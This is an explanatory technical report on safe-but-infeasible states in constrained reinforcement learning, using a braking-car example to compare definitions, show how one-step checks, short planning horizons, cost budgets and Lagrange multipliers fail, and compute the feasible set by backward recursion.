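# Safe-but-infeasible states in constrained reinforcement learning, and how to identify them

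## What a safe-but-infeasible state is

A safe-but-infeasible state satisfies every safety constraint now, but no sequence of actions from that state can avoid a later violation. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s with an obstacle 4 m ahead has not hit anything yet, but its brakes cannot stop it in time.

Such states arise in any system with momentum or limited actuators, such as a vehicle, a legged robot or a gas turbine. They cause particular trouble in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. An engineer can usually list the violations, such as a collision or a fall. Listing the states that lead to them unavoidably is much harder, because it requires knowing how the system moves (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*).

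### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each time step, the system is in a state x, a list of numbers that describes its situation. For the car, these numbers are its distance to the obstacle and its speed. A policy π maps the state to an action u, such as how hard to brake. The system then moves to the next state x′ = f(x, u), and the learner receives a reward, a number that scores the step.

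The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards for following that policy from each state.

The function f describes the dynamics. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. An engineer may derive it from physics, or the learner may fit it to recorded data. The definitions below assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, except where they explicitly include chance.

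### Two ways to state a safety requirement

The older and more common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up above, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Each step carries a cost c as well as a reward, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The learner maximises reward subject to a budget b on the expected discounted cost:

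E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

The symbol E stands for an average over everything that can vary, including the starting state. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object to this average in *Feasible Actor-Critic*. Suppose that the budget b is 0.1 and a collision has a cost of 1. A policy that always crashes from one tenth of the starting states and never from the rest stays within the budget, and the constraint doesn't identify which tenth. Some variants limit a high percentile of the cost instead of the mean, but Ma and colleagues note that these still pool the starting states, so a particular state can remain unsafe.

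The alternative is a state constraint, a condition that must hold at every step:

h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The function h measures how close the system is to violating the constraint. In this report, h(x) ≤ 0 means the constraint holds and h(x) > 0 means it is violated; several papers use the opposite sign. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the cumulative limit becomes a state constraint, because it allows no cost at any step. With any larger budget, the two formulations impose different requirements.

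### The formal definitions

A state constraint divides all states into three groups.

- A violating state breaks the constraint now: h(x) > 0.
- A feasible state is one from which at least one policy keeps h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step, forever.
- A safe-but-infeasible state has h(x) ≤ 0, but every policy that starts there reaches some later step with h(xₜ) > 0.

The feasible set, which contains all feasible states, is a subset of the states that satisfy the constraint. The other states that satisfy the constraint are safe but infeasible.

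A feasible state has at least one action that leads to another feasible state, because the rest of a safe trajectory is also safe. Every action from a safe-but-infeasible state leads to either a violating state or another safe-but-infeasible state, because a feasible successor would make the original state feasible. Once the system enters a safe-but-infeasible state, better decisions can only delay the violation or make it less severe.

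### A braking car

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an emergency-braking task that is small enough to work through by hand. The state is the distance d to a fixed obstacle, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. The action a is the acceleration, which lies between −10 and 0 m/s², so the car can brake or coast but cannot speed up. One step lasts 0.1 s:

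dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 0.1 vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.1 aₜ

The constraint function is h = −d, which is positive once the car has passed into the obstacle. A distance of exactly zero satisfies the constraint. The reward is −a², so the total reward is highest when the car brakes as gently as possible. Stopping from 10 m/s at full braking takes 10 steps and gives an undiscounted reward of −1,000. Braking half as hard takes 20 steps and gives −500, but the car travels 10.5 m before it stops.

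Full braking removes 1 m/s per step, so from 10 m/s the car covers 0.1 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 5.5 m before stopping. The table shows full braking from three starting distances, all at 10 m/s.

| Step | Speed (m/s) | Start at 4.0 m | Start at 5.2 m | Start at 5.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
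| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3 | – | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2 | – | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 1 | – | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | – | – | 0.0 |

Under full braking from (4 m, 10 m/s), the distance reaches 0.0 m at step 5, with the car still moving at 5 m/s, and −0.5 m at step 6. Full braking gives the lowest speed and the greatest remaining distance at every step, so any gentler policy collides at least as early. The state (4 m, 10 m/s) is therefore safe-but-infeasible. The state (5.5 m, 10 m/s) is feasible, because full braking stops the car at exactly 0 m.

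In the stepwise model, the car travels each whole step at the speed it had when the step began, so the brakes take effect one step late. At whole-number speeds, the exact stopping distance is v²/20 + v/20. Under continuous braking at 10 m/s², it is v²/20, or 5.0 m from 10 m/s, and Yang and colleagues use that formula to describe this car's feasible set. The extra term in the stepwise model adds half a metre at 10 m/s and one metre at 20 m/s.

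The middle column of the table lies in this gap. The continuous formula classes (5.2 m, 10 m/s) as feasible with 20 cm to spare, but the simulated car is 20 cm past the obstacle's edge at step 9. At 10 m/s, every state from 5.0 m up to just under 5.5 m has the same problem. Classing an infeasible state as feasible is a false-feasible error, which is more dangerous than the reverse. The formula describes an ideal car that brakes continuously well, but it is slightly wrong for the system in which the policy trains.

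The violation horizon H* is the largest number of steps that can pass between a safe-but-infeasible state and the violation. In the example, if the car never exceeds 10 m/s, H* is 10 steps, or one second. From 5.45 m, the car doesn't collide until step 10. Thomas and colleagues assume that H* is finite, which rules out systems where a violation is certain but can take arbitrarily long to happen.

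Feasibility depends on the whole system, including the limits on its actions. If the brakes were twice as strong, the car would stop from 10 m/s in 3.0 m, and (4 m, 10 m/s) would become feasible with the same obstacle and constraint. Ma and colleagues draw a similar braking example, but with a weaker brake of 5 m/s², so their boundary is for a different car from Yang and colleagues'. The continuous formula gives their car a stopping distance of 10 m from the same speed.

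### One policy failing and every policy failing

Starting from (8 m, 10 m/s), a policy that coasts until the obstacle is 5 m away and then brakes fully will collide, because it needs 5.5 m to stop. A policy that starts braking at 6 m from the obstacle stops with half a metre left. The starting state is therefore feasible, and the collision results from the first policy's late braking.

The feasible set of a policy is the set of states from which that policy stays safe. The feasible set itself is the union of these sets over all policies. In the car example, full braking stays safe from every feasible state, so its feasible set is the whole feasible set. But full braking earns poor reward, so a learner has reason to look for another policy.

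If a run ends with the car at rest in front of the obstacle, that one run proves its starting state was feasible. A collision doesn't prove the starting state was infeasible, because by definition every possible policy must fail from an infeasible state, and the run tested only one. Data from an unskilled driver will therefore make many feasible states look infeasible.

### A solution now and a solution always

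A computer cannot check infinitely many future constraints, so algorithms usually replace the constraint on h over all future steps with a shorter one that the designer chooses. Yang and colleagues call this a virtual-time constraint because it applies to the trajectory the algorithm computes, not the one the car drives. They write it as g(x) ≤ 0 over n steps and require only that it be at least as strict as the true constraint at the current step. "Feasible" then has two meanings, which they name separately.

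A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the substitute constraint from there. Suppose the substitute constraint requires d ≥ 0 now and over the next five steps. From (4 m, 10 m/s), full braking brings the distance to exactly 0.0 at step 5, so the state is initially feasible. One step later the car is at (3 m, 9 m/s), where even full braking leads to a collision within the next five steps, so this state is not initially feasible. A safe-but-infeasible state can therefore be initially feasible, and initial feasibility can be lost from one step to the next.

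Endless feasibility means that the problem keeps having a solution. Yang and colleagues call a state endlessly feasible only if it is initially feasible and every later state is too, whichever initially feasible policy the system follows at each step. For example, coasting from (6 m, 10 m/s) satisfies the five-step constraint, so the car may coast to 5 m. Coasting satisfies the constraint there as well, so the car may coast to 4 m, from which even full braking leads to a state with no solution. The state (6 m, 10 m/s) is therefore feasible, since braking at once would have kept the car safe, but it is not endlessly feasible under this five-step constraint.

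The strictness is needed because the algorithm chooses among the admissible policies by reward. If only some of them are safe in the long run, the constraint does not steer the algorithm towards those. Endless feasibility of a policy is a weaker condition, which requires only that this one policy keeps satisfying the substitute constraint along its own trajectory, as full braking does from (6 m, 10 m/s).

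Yang and colleagues prove that the union of the endlessly feasible regions over all possible substitute constraints equals the feasible set, because it contains exactly the states from which some policy satisfies the true constraint forever. A further result covers substitutes weaker than the true constraint, such as one that checks h over only a few steps. If a designer weakens such a substitute further, for example by shortening its horizon, the initially feasible region can only grow, taking in more doomed states, while the endlessly feasible region can only shrink. The true feasible set lies between them. This result does not apply to substitutes stricter than the true constraint, where loosening can enlarge the endlessly feasible region too. In the braking task, Yang and colleagues relaxed an overcautious constraint by reducing the required distance it was built on from 0.5v², which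 is 50 m at 10 m/s, towards 0.05v², and both regions grew. Both regions equal the true feasible set if the constraint requires the current state to satisfy h and the next state to be feasible, but a designer must already know the feasible set to write that constraint.

### The same idea under other names

Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the viability kernel in the 1980s as part of viability theory, the study of systems that must evolve within constraints. *Viability Theory* (Aubin et al., 2011) defines the discrete version as the set of initial states from which at least one evolution stays within the constraints forever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin define the kernel of a set K in continuous time as the set of states in K from which some control keeps the system in K at all times t ≥ 0. If K is the set of states with h(x) ≤ 0, the kernel is the feasible set, and the safe-but-infeasible states are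 the states in K outside the kernel.

In the early 2000s, the roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama proposed the inevitable collision state in *Inevitable collision states*, defining it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition covers the motion of obstacles as well as the robot's own, so a parked robot can be in such a state if an obstacle is moving towards it. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* later connected inevitable collision states to viability kernels and adapted an algorithm for viability kernels to robot motion.

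*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on motion planning, limits the idea to states from which a collision is unavoidable. A car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse is trapped, but it is not in the region because it can stop and stay still. The region grows with the square of the speed, as the car's stopping distance roughly does. If a system can stop instantly, the region shrinks to the obstacles.

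*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) classifies states more finely. It attaches damage to transitions, calling a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. It is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or can lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. For the car at 10 m/s, with a collision as the fatal event, distances below 5.5 m are supercritical, and distances from 5.5 m to just under 6.5 m are critical because coasting for one step leads to a supercritical state.

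Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified gas turbine, in which more fuel yields more power but also a damaging hum. They note that many states that look safe from their current reward are supercritical, and an example can be worked out from their equations. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 4, the reward is about 2.7, more than twice the optimal policy's average of 1.166. Even if fuel is cut as fast as the controls allow, the humming rises to 6.8 and then 10.9 over the next two steps. The reward after the second step is about −2.0, below the damage threshold of −1, and every other pair of actions makes it lower.

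Thomas and colleagues, who train the policy with a penalty for violations, define an "irrecoverable" state as one that is not itself a violation but from which every sequence of actions leads to one. This is almost exactly the definition of a safe-but-infeasible state. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), who present a method for learning a safety filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, return to Aubin's vocabulary and write "safe but unviable". Their examples are a car on a slope whose engine is too weak to climb back, and a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet reached the ground.

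These definitions agree on the braking car but differ in other cases, mostly in how they treat chance. Hans and colleagues require a guarantee, so they count an action as fatal if it has any positive probability of a fatal transition. Eisele and colleagues call a state viable if some policy avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ over a finite horizon of T steps. They use this weaker requirement because they allow random disturbances of unlimited size, under which they can make no claim about an infinite horizon. For example, a failure chance of one in a thousand per step leaves only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand steps. Ma and colleagues define feasibility by expected discounted cost, so with a budget above zero a state can be feasible even though violations sometimes follow from it.

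The meaning of "safe" varies even more, and Eisele and colleagues warn that the literature uses "safe states" inconsistently. The table below classifies three states of the braking car, all at 10 m/s, using the terms of four papers. It assumes no randomness, a zero cost budget for Ma and colleagues, and a horizon of at least six steps for Eisele and colleagues.

| Paper | 4 m | 6 m | 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
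| Hans and colleagues | supercritical, not safe | critical, not safe | safe |
| Thomas and colleagues | irrecoverable, hence unsafe | safe | safe |
| Ma and colleagues | infeasible, unsafe under every policy | feasible, safe only under a suitable policy | feasible, safe only under a suitable policy |
| Eisele and colleagues | safe but unviable | safe and viable | safe and viable |

The claim that a robot "visited only safe states" is therefore strong if "safe" is used as Hans and colleagues define it. Under Eisele and colleagues' definition, it means only that the robot has not failed yet, so the car 4 m from the obstacle would count as safe.

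## How policies become unsafe when these states are ignored

Most methods for safe reinforcement learning replace a feasibility test with something easier to compute: a check on the next state, a plan over the next few steps, a limit on average cost, or a penalty for violations. All four can let a policy enter safe-but-infeasible states, and the penalty can also distort the policy's behaviour in feasible states.

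### One-step checks

The simplest safeguard checks only whether the policy's proposed action would violate the constraint at the next step and, if so, substitutes a nearby action that would not. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents such a safeguard, called the safety layer, for physical systems that must never violate a constraint, even during exploration.

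The layer needs to predict how an action changes the constraint function h. It uses a linear model:

h(x′) ≈ h(x) + g(x)·u

Here g(x) contains one number for each component of the action, the predicted change in h per unit of that component. A small neural network computes these numbers from the state. It trains once, before the reinforcement learning begins, on single steps recorded under random actions. The layer then picks the action closest to the policy's proposal π(x) for which the predicted h(x′) is at most zero. If at most one constraint matters at a time, the answer is a short formula:

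u* = π(x) − k g(x), with k = max(0, (h(x) + g(x)·π(x)) / (g(x)·g(x)))

If the proposed action passes the check, k is zero and the layer leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the layer shifts the action just enough to bring the predicted h(x′) down to zero.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the learner moved a ball towards a target by setting its velocity, and in the other two it used thrusters to steer a spaceship between walls. With the layer, the learner violated no constraints in 10 runs of each task. The researchers also tried the usual alternative, a reward penalty near the walls, with six different margins, and many episodes ended in a violation at every margin. In the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer converged to a good policy.

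These results depend on a safety margin. Dalal and colleagues tightened the constraints to allow for inertia. The ball could move in a box 1 unit wide, but the layer began correcting it 0.1 units from each wall. The spaceship's corridor was also 1 unit wide, with a margin of 0.05 units. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be unattainable in general because some actions have long-term effects, and they limit their claim to systems in which one or a few actions can correct the course.

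In the braking car example, a one-step check cannot correct the action. The brakes take effect one step late, so the next distance, d − 0.1v, does not depend on the current acceleration, and in any given state all actions pass the check or all fail. The true value of g is therefore zero, and the formula for k would divide by zero.

Suppose the car coasts from (8 m, 10 m/s). At step 2 it is 6 m from the obstacle, and full braking would still stop it in time. At step 3 it is 5 m away but needs 5.5 m to stop, so the state is safe-but-infeasible. The one-step check first fails at step 8, six steps after the last chance to brake in time. The distance is then 0 m and will be −1 m at the next step whatever the car does.

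This is only partly due to the order in which the simulation updates distance and speed. If it updated speed first, full braking would reduce the distance travelled in the next step by 0.1 m. At 10 m/s, the check could then change an action only between 0.9 m and 1.0 m from the obstacle, which is too late because the car would need 4.5 m to stop.

A fixed margin suits only one speed. A margin of 5.5 m is right for a car at 10 m/s if the car brakes fully as soon as the check fails. At 5 m/s the car needs only 1.5 m, so it stops far too early, and at 20 m/s it needs 21 m, so it can't stop in time.

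Control engineers describe this delay by the constraint's relative degree, the number of times it must be differentiated with respect to time before the action appears. The relative degree is two for the car's distance, because the first derivative involves only speed and the second involves acceleration. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) uses the term "generalized inertia" for the quantities that the action cannot change directly. A controller must be able to remove this inertia before the system reaches the limit, which for the car means stopping before the distance runs out.

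A one-step constraint can include the speed. One standard form, a high-order control barrier function, would require the car's deceleration b to satisfy

b ≥ 2κv − κ²d

where κ is a constant that the designer tunes. With κ = 4, the state (4 m, 10 m/s) requires 16 m/s² of braking, more than the available 10, so the constraint has no solution. With κ = 8, the right-hand side falls to −96, and even coasting passes. But the car is still too close to stop. If it coasts on, the required braking exceeds 10 m/s² again at about 2.3 m.

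*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation with a position limit and force control. When the solution first disappeared, raising κ from 4 to 8 restored it only temporarily. Maximum braking from the start also failed. The paper recommends checking whether the constraint can be maintained at all before retuning it.

In recorded runs, this failure typically shows up as a safeguard that rarely changes an action and then finds no admissible action just before a violation. It can happen even when one-step predictions are accurate, since the car's next distance is perfectly predictable. Dalal and colleagues found that one way of collecting data lowered their model's prediction error but made the safety layer worse.

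### Short planning horizons

Model predictive control plans further ahead. At every step, the controller plans a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first one, and plans again. Yang and colleagues applied it to the braking car, using plans that maximised reward over 10 steps but had to keep the distance non-negative only over the first n. They varied n and ran an episode from every starting state.

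With small n, the controller found acceptable plans in many states from which a collision was already unavoidable, and it crashed from many states where full braking would have prevented a collision. As n increased, the set of states with an acceptable plan shrank and the set of states from which the controller stayed safe grew. At n = 10, both sets nearly matched the true feasible set.

At 10 m/s under full braking, the car covers 1.9 m in two steps, 4.0 m in five and 5.5 m in ten, so these are the shortest distances at which an acceptable plan exists. Coasting covers 1 m per step and does not reduce the reward, so the controller coasts for as long as the constraint allows.

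| Constraint horizon n | Shortest distance with an acceptable plan | Controller starts braking below | Result from 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1.9 m | 2 m | always collides |
| 5 steps | 4.0 m | 5 m | always collides |
| 10 steps | 5.5 m | 10 m | stops from every feasible distance |

With n = 5, as shown earlier, the car at 4 m has an acceptable plan even though it cannot avoid a collision. A car 100 m away could stop easily, but the controller lets it coast until it is less than 5 m away, and then it collides too.

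Both errors occur because dropping the later constraints adds plans that the controller may choose. An added plan makes the problem look solvable in an infeasible state, while in a feasible state it may earn the highest reward, and the controller then follows it into an infeasible state.

Ten steps are enough here because they match the violation horizon H* for this speed, so every safe-but-infeasible state leads to a violation within the plan. At 20 m/s, ten steps are too short. The car coasts 20 m in that time, so the controller starts braking only when less than 20 m remain, but the car needs 21 m to stop.

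Even a horizon of exactly H* can allow an action that leads to an infeasible state. From (6.4 m, 10 m/s), the car can coast for one step, brake fully for nine, and reach exactly 0 m at step 10 while still moving at 1 m/s. This plan satisfies the ten-step constraint, but its first action leads to (5.4 m, 10 m/s), which is infeasible. Yang and colleagues' controller avoids this plan because their reward favours gentle, early braking, but a controller rewarded for late braking would not. Extending the constraint horizon by one step fixes the problem, because the next state must then pass a full check of H* steps.

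The sign of a short horizon is that the car departs from its own plans. In Yang and colleagues' example with a five-step horizon, the plans made at steps 2 and 3 differ from the path the car later takes. From step 4 onwards, the plans match the path again, but only because the car is braking as hard as it can and will crash anyway.

More training does not remove this error, because training brings a policy closer to the best solution of the problem it is given, and with a five-step constraint the best solution still brakes too late. Yang and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning policy with the ten-step constraint. It was safe from few states after 10 training iterations and came close to the model predictive controller after 10,000.

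### Cumulative-cost limits

A limit on expected cumulative cost covers the whole future, but it adds up costs over time and over starting states. A policy can therefore give up safety at some times or from some starting states to gain reward at others.

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the discount factor is 0.99, and the budget is 0.1. A car starts 230 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and coasts. It enters the obstacle at step 231, about 23 seconds later. The discounted cost is 0.99²³¹, or about 0.098, which is within the budget. Coasting has zero reward and every way of stopping has a negative reward, so the best policy within this budget is to coast into the obstacle.

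The budget applies only to the cost counted from the start. When the car is 100 steps from the collision, the cost counted from its current state is 0.366, above the budget of 0.1, but the constraint does not apply there. If the same budget applied at every state, the coasting car would exceed it 229 steps before the collision.

Averaging over starting states adds to the problem. If crashes happen after 100 steps, the policy can crash from 27 percent of its starting states and still be within the budget. Without the discount, late crashes would count in full, but the policy could still crash from some starting states as long as the average stayed within the budget.

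Ma and colleagues measured the effect of averaging in two simulated tasks in which a robot moves towards goals among obstacles. The limit allowed 10 percent of actions to be dangerous. They compared their own method, which applies the limit to each state separately, with three standard methods that limit the average. In the car task, PPO-Lagrangian, one of the standard methods, averaged 9.8 percent, just inside the limit, but exceeded the limit in 47 of its 100 test episodes. Ma and colleagues' method exceeded it in 8. In the other task, their method exceeded it in 3 episodes, compared with 52 to 73 for the standard methods.

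The distribution of costs during training shows why. With TRPO-Lagrangian, another standard method, the estimated costs of individual states clustered around the limit, and about half of the states exceeded it.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of separate limits. Ma and colleagues' method was more cautious overall, with an average rate of about 6 percent in both tasks, and it earned less reward (7.5 against 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian in the car task). It also used a different underlying learning algorithm. Even without the comparison, though, the average of 9.8 percent alone did not show that 47 episodes broke the limit.

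Setting the budget of a cumulative limit to zero restores the state constraint for any discount factor. The coasting car then fails the constraint, because 0.098 is more than zero. However, a zero budget makes learning harder in several ways.

First, the problem may have no solution. If even a small share of starting states are safe-but-infeasible, every policy has a positive expected cost. The designer would have to identify those states and remove them from the training set.

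Second, an untrained policy is far from zero cost. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a randomly initialised policy needs many updates before it can satisfy a strict constraint. Until it does, some algorithms only minimise violations, which stops reward learning and makes the policy overly conservative. Exploration adds to the violations at the edge of the feasible set. From the state (5.5 m, 10 m/s), only full braking is safe, so a learner that varies its actions at random will sometimes crash.

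Third, a zero budget removes an assumption that many convergence proofs rely on. The Slater condition requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, which is impossible when costs are non-negative and the budget is zero. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) describes the condition as mild in practice, because designers usually know of such a policy. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that, without the condition, an algorithm learning from data that another policy collected cannot guarantee zero violation. The proof relies on specially constructed hard problems, so learning may still succeed on a particular task.

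A designer can detect the averaging problem by recording costs separately for each starting state and counting the episodes that exceed the limit. Crashes late in long runs suggest that discounting is the cause.

### Lagrange multipliers that grow without limit

Many algorithms enforce a cost limit by turning it into a penalty. They maximise

J(π) − λ (C(π) − b)

where J is the expected reward, C the expected cost and b the budget. The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the algorithm learns along with the policy. In the scheme of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy adapts quickly to the current λ, while λ rises slowly until the policy satisfies the constraint. A typical update adds a small multiple of the excess cost:

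λ ← max(0, λ + β (C(π) − b))

where β is the learning rate. If some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, λ has a natural ceiling. Suppose that this policy's cost is ξ below the budget. When the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the original one, the best multiplier is at most (J* − J̄)/ξ, where J* is the best reward within the budget and J̄ is the reward of the policy with room to spare. The ceiling rises as ξ shrinks, and with a zero budget the formula gives no ceiling at all.

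If no policy can satisfy the constraint, the excess cost is positive at every update, so λ keeps rising. Ma and colleagues prove this for the multiplier of a single infeasible state. The multiplier's gradient is the state's cost minus the limit, which is positive under every policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) also notes that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier.

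When all states share a single multiplier, the effect spreads to feasible states. Suppose one training run in ten starts at (4 m, 10 m/s) and the others start at (30 m, 10 m/s). From 4 m, full braking only delays the collision to step 6, at a discounted cost of 0.94. The average cost is therefore at least 0.094, however well the policy behaves from 30 m. With a budget of 0.05, λ rises by at least 0.044β at every update and grows without limit.

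With perfect cost estimates, this growth in λ would do little harm 30 m from the obstacle. Gentle braking and full braking both have zero collision cost there, so the policy would still choose gentle braking for its higher reward. But learned estimates contain errors, and λ multiplies them. Braking at half strength earns 500 points more than full braking. Once λ passes 50,000, an error of 0.01 in the estimated collision cost can outweigh that difference. The policy may then brake fully at 30 m because of a few runs that start where a collision is already unavoidable.

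A looser budget stops the growth but still distorts behaviour. With a budget of 0.1, the infeasible starts use up at least 0.094, which leaves an average cost of at most about 0.0065 for each feasible start. How strictly the algorithm treats feasible states then depends on how many infeasible ones are in the training set.

There is little direct evidence for this distortion. Ma and colleagues argue that continuing to optimise infeasible starting states damages performance, but they did not isolate the effect in an experiment. In their tests on walking robots with a speed limit, the two methods with a shared multiplier oscillated during training and exceeded the limit in some tasks. These results fit the argument, but Lagrangian methods are also known to oscillate when every state is feasible.

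A multiplier that keeps rising after the average cost has levelled off above the budget can be a sign that the training set contains infeasible states, but a policy that has stopped improving for another reason produces the same pattern. Recording the cost from each starting state helps to distinguish these causes. If a few starting states keep a high cost under every policy tried, including full braking, they are probably infeasible.

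One remedy is to give each state its own multiplier. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), only the multipliers of infeasible starting states go to infinity, so the policy ignores reward there but still balances reward against safety elsewhere. Per-state multipliers also cause training problems, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that stabilising techniques designed for a single multiplier are inadequate for them.

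## Computing the feasible set when the dynamics are known

A designer who knows the dynamics function f can compute the feasible set without training anything. The method starts from the violating states and works backwards, one time step per round, until it has found every state from which all policies lead to a violation.

### The backward recursion

Let B₀ be the set of violating states. Each round adds every state from which all actions lead into the set found so far:

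B₀ = {x : h(x) > 0}

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ {x : f(x, u) is in Bₖ for every action u}

The algorithm stops at the first round that adds nothing.

After k rounds, Bₖ contains exactly the states from which every policy violates the constraint within k steps. Once a round adds no states, every state outside Bₖ has at least one action that keeps the system outside Bₖ. A policy that always takes such an action never violates the constraint, so the states outside Bₖ form the feasible set. The states in Bₖ that satisfy h(x) ≤ 0 are safe-but-infeasible.

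For the braking car, let bₖ(v) be the distance below which a car at speed v belongs to Bₖ. Only full braking needs checking, because it leaves the car with the lowest speed and so the best chance of stopping. For speeds of at least 1 m/s, this gives

bₖ₊₁(v) = 0.1v + bₖ(v − 1), with b₀ = 0

At 10 m/s, the first round adds every distance below 1.0 m, because the car travels that far before the brakes take effect. The second round adds every distance below 1.0 + b₁(9) = 1.9 m. The table shows how the boundary moves at three speeds.

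| Round | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 | 0.9 m | 1.9 m | 3.9 m |
| 3 | 1.2 m | 2.7 m | 5.7 m |
| 4 | 1.4 m | 3.4 m | 7.4 m |
| 5 | 1.5 m | 4.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 6 | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 10.5 m |
| 7 | 1.5 m | 4.9 m | 11.9 m |
| 8 | 1.5 m | 5.2 m | 13.2 m |
| 9 | 1.5 m | 5.4 m | 14.4 m |
| 10 | 1.5 m | 5.5 m | 15.5 m |

The state (4 m, 10 m/s) enters the set in round 6, because full braking delays its collision to step 6.

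At 10 m/s the boundary stops moving after ten rounds, and ten is the violation horizon H* for cars up to that speed. At 20 m/s it stops after 20 rounds, at 21.0 m. The algorithm therefore has to run until no state's label changes at any speed. Stopping early causes the same error as planning with a short horizon.

If the system has finitely many states, the algorithm finishes, since each round before the last adds at least one state. With infinitely many states, it finishes only if H* is finite.

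The final set also shows which actions are safe in each feasible state. From (6 m, 10 m/s), the next distance is 5.0 m. The car can stop from there if its speed is at most 9.5 m/s, so any braking of 5 m/s² or more is safe. A policy can choose among the safe actions to maximise reward.

### Three feasibility functions

The recursion on sets determines only whether each state is feasible. A feasibility function F(x) can provide more information. It condenses all future constraints into one number, with F(x) ≤ 0 for feasible states. Yang and colleagues describe three such functions. In the recursions below, x′ is the next state, and c(x) is 1 if x violates the constraint and 0 otherwise.

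The cost value function is the discounted number of violating steps, c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …, under the policy that makes this sum smallest:

F(x) = c(x) + γ minᵤ F(x′)

The reachability function is the worst value of h along the trajectory, under the policy that keeps this worst value lowest:

F(x) = max{h(x), minᵤ F(x′)}

The constraint decay function is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to the first violation, under the policy that delays it longest. If no violation ever happens, N is infinite and the function is zero:

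F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ minᵤ F(x′)

Each function also has a version for a single policy, in which that policy's action replaces the minimum over actions. The policy's feasible set is the set of states where this version is at most zero. For example, a car at (8 m, 10 m/s) that coasts until it is 5 m from the obstacle's edge and then brakes fully stops 0.5 m past the edge, so this policy's reachability function is 0.5 at that state. The optimal reachability function there is −2.5, because braking fully right away stops the car 2.5 m short.

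The table gives the optimal functions at four states, with γ = 0.99.

| State | Cost value | Reachability | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 10 m/s | 94.1 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 0 m, 5 m/s | 99.0 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| 5.5 m, 10 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 m, 10 m/s | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

From (4 m, 10 m/s), the best the car can do is stop 1.5 m past the obstacle's edge, so the reachability function is 1.5. The first violation comes at step 6, so the constraint decay function is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. The cost value function is so large because the simulated car stays in the obstacle and incurs a cost at every later step. It would also be about 0.94 if the run ended at the first violation.

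The state (0 m, 5 m/s) lies on the same trajectory, five steps later. The reachability function is 1.5 at both states, so it measures how bad the violation will be but not how soon it will happen. The constraint decay function rises from 0.94 to 0.99 as the violation approaches, but it would take the same values if the car overshot by only 1 cm. The cost value function depends on the timing and number of violating steps, but not on how far the car overshoots.

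For feasible states, only the reachability function shows the margin. The other two are zero at both 5.5 m and 8 m. They also jump at the boundary of the feasible set. At (5.49 m, 10 m/s), the constraint decay function is 0.90, while the reachability function is 0.01. The reachability function is this informative only when h is graded, such as a distance. If h can record only whether a violation occurred, the reachability function becomes a yes-or-no function too.

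A computer can find the reachability function by starting from F = h and applying the recursion until F stops changing. At (4 m, 10 m/s), the value begins at −4.0, reaches 0.0 in round 5 and 0.5 in round 6, and stays at 1.5 from round 10 on. After k rounds, the states with F > 0 are exactly the set Bₖ.

The starting point matters because the recursion has other solutions. If h never exceeds 100, setting F = 100 everywhere also satisfies it but would class every state as infeasible. The discounted versions that learning algorithms use have only one solution.

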